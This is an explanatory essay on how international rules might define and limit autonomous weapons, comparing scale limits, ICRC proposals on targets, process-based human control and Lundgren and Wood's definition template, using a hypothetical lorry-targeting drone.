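Two weapons can perform the same critical functions but pose very different risks. Suppose civilian lorries that match the altered drone's target profile appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes will encounter an average of 0.05 lorries per mission, or one every 20 missions. A drone that searches 400 square kilometres for five hours will encounter an average of 40 per mission. If its commander allows only two attacks per mission, it can hit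 at most two of them.

The UN experts' December 2025 draft asked states to limit four measurable quantities that make up the scale of an operation: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. It also asked them to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that people could deactivate it in time or it could disable itself.

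Limits on where and how long a drone may search are easier to check than most requirements for human control. An inspector can read the search boundary and timer from the drone's settings, and testers can fly it to the boundary to see whether it turns back. But these limits do not help the drone identify targets more accurately. A drone confined to one square kilometre for five minutes can still destroy a school bus if its commander chose an area with civilian traffic.

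In its August paper, the ICRC proposed two stricter rules about targets. One would ban weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC could think of few realistic combat situations in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because the weapon might hit wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

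The other proposed rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Under the law of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target through its use, but it stops being one when that use ends. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The rule would allow the example drone to attack an army's missile carrier but not a hired bread lorry full of shells, because the lorry is a lawful target only until it is unloaded, and the drone might not detect the unloading.

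Commanders may object that enemies would hide military equipment in civilian vehicles such as bread lorries. Enemies might do so, but the rule would not prevent attacks on those lorries; it would require a person to select them. The larger weakness is that "military by nature" describes the object and not the people around it, so the drone could attack a missile carrier parked beside a clinic without breaking this particular rule.

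Neither proposal was binding by the end of the Review Conference, and the ICRC was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people.

### Judging the whole targeting process

Another school of thought holds that human control should not be assessed by looking at the machine's functions. *Expert Meeting* (2021), a collection of papers on autonomous weapons, includes one by Richard Moyes on human control over individual attacks and another by Merel Ekelhof on human control in the targeting process. The papers' titles suggest measuring either how much control a person has over a given attack or how much control an armed force has over everything that leads to it.

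Ekelhof describes how people plan an ordinary air strike. Analysts identify a building, lawyers check that it is a lawful target, specialists choose a bomb and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves the attack. Hours later, a pilot releases a guided bomb at a set of coordinates, sometimes without seeing the building. The pilot performs the last critical function by hand but makes hardly any of the judgements. If a machine released the bomb at the same coordinates, people would have about as much control over the choice of target.

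This also explains why a person's approval can give them little real control. An officer who accepts a nominated target in 20 seconds formally controls the selection, but whoever chose the data and set the threshold for calling a person a militant had already made the important judgements. Reviewers would ask about that threshold if they examined the whole process, but if they examined only the critical functions, they would stop at the officer's approval.

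A serious drawback of this approach is that almost any force can point to plenty of human activity. Two hundred people might plan a mission and still leave the drone to choose which lorry to hit, and after a mistake each of them could say that somebody else was responsible. To help address this, reviewers can ask who made the judgement at each step, from finding a target to assessing it, and what that person knew. But a foreign inspector would find a headquarters' working habits much harder to examine than a drone.

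States can combine the two approaches. The December 2025 draft used the critical functions to determine which weapons it covered. Its later sections dealt with the people around the weapon, and called for a responsible chain of command, training, understandable displays and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The functions work well for identifying weapons that need scrutiny, but the process is a better guide to whether the control over them is adequate. The drawback of this arrangement is that the process requirements never apply to systems excluded by the critical functions test, such as target-nomination software.

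### A definition with blanks to fill in

Lundgren and Wood conclude that no single definition can serve every purpose, and they propose a base definition that drafters can extend. Under it, an autonomous weapon is a "machine-based" weapon system that, when activated and functioning properly, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". The term "machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers. The requirement of proper functioning prevents a state from claiming that a weapon is exempt while its sensor is broken.

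Drafters then add terms for the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, and whether the weapon attacks people or objects. The altered drone, which fires unless its operator objects, might have this definition:

*A machine-based anti-materiel weapon system, with autonomy of level 6 in target identification and engagement, that, if functioning properly and once activated, can identify and attack vehicles without contemporaneous human input.*

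Level 6 here refers to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, on which the machine acts unless a person stops it. Lundgren and Wood let the drafter choose the scale but want the definition followed by an explanation of each level. "Anti-materiel" means that the drone targets objects, but attacking them can still kill people, since most lorries have drivers. Lundgren and Wood point out that such weapons may be lethal by design.

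The unaltered drone does not meet the base definition, because its operator accepts every label and releases the missile. It can still meet the refined version with blanks for functions, in which the named functions replace "identify, select, and engage". If a drafter fills in "flight control and navigation", a drone that holds its height and follows a route counts as an autonomous weapon system, even though a person carries out every attack. A refinement should cover a smaller class than the base definition, but this one includes machines that the base excludes. Drafters can prevent this by keeping the three original functions compulsory, or by starting from Lundgren and Wood's separate base definition of an "autonomous system", which does not mention weapons.

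Their template also has one blank for the level but several for the functions. The unaltered drone flies its own detours at level 6 and proposes labels at level 5, so a drafter would have to write a level beside each function.

The greater risk is political, because a set of optional terms lets every ministry write a definition that serves its own interests. Lundgren and Wood criticise Britain's 2017 definition for doing this, and propose that the interested parties draft definitions together and be open about their political aims. This may work for engineers and officials within one alliance, but it seems harder at the UN, where the experts needed three years to agree on their set of elements and Turkey put its own reading of them on record before the group had adopted the report.

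The template is more useful for comparing rules than for replacing them. Directive 3000.09 and paragraph 25 both leave the level blank, cover selection and engagement, and include weapons that attack objects as well as people, whereas the ICRC's proposed ban specifies "anti-personnel". Lundgren and Wood's list of optional terms includes swarming, movement and electronic warfare, but not duration, area or number of engagements. They allow drafters to add terms, and these three would distinguish the drone that meets one civilian lorry in 20 missions from the drone that meets 40 in a day.
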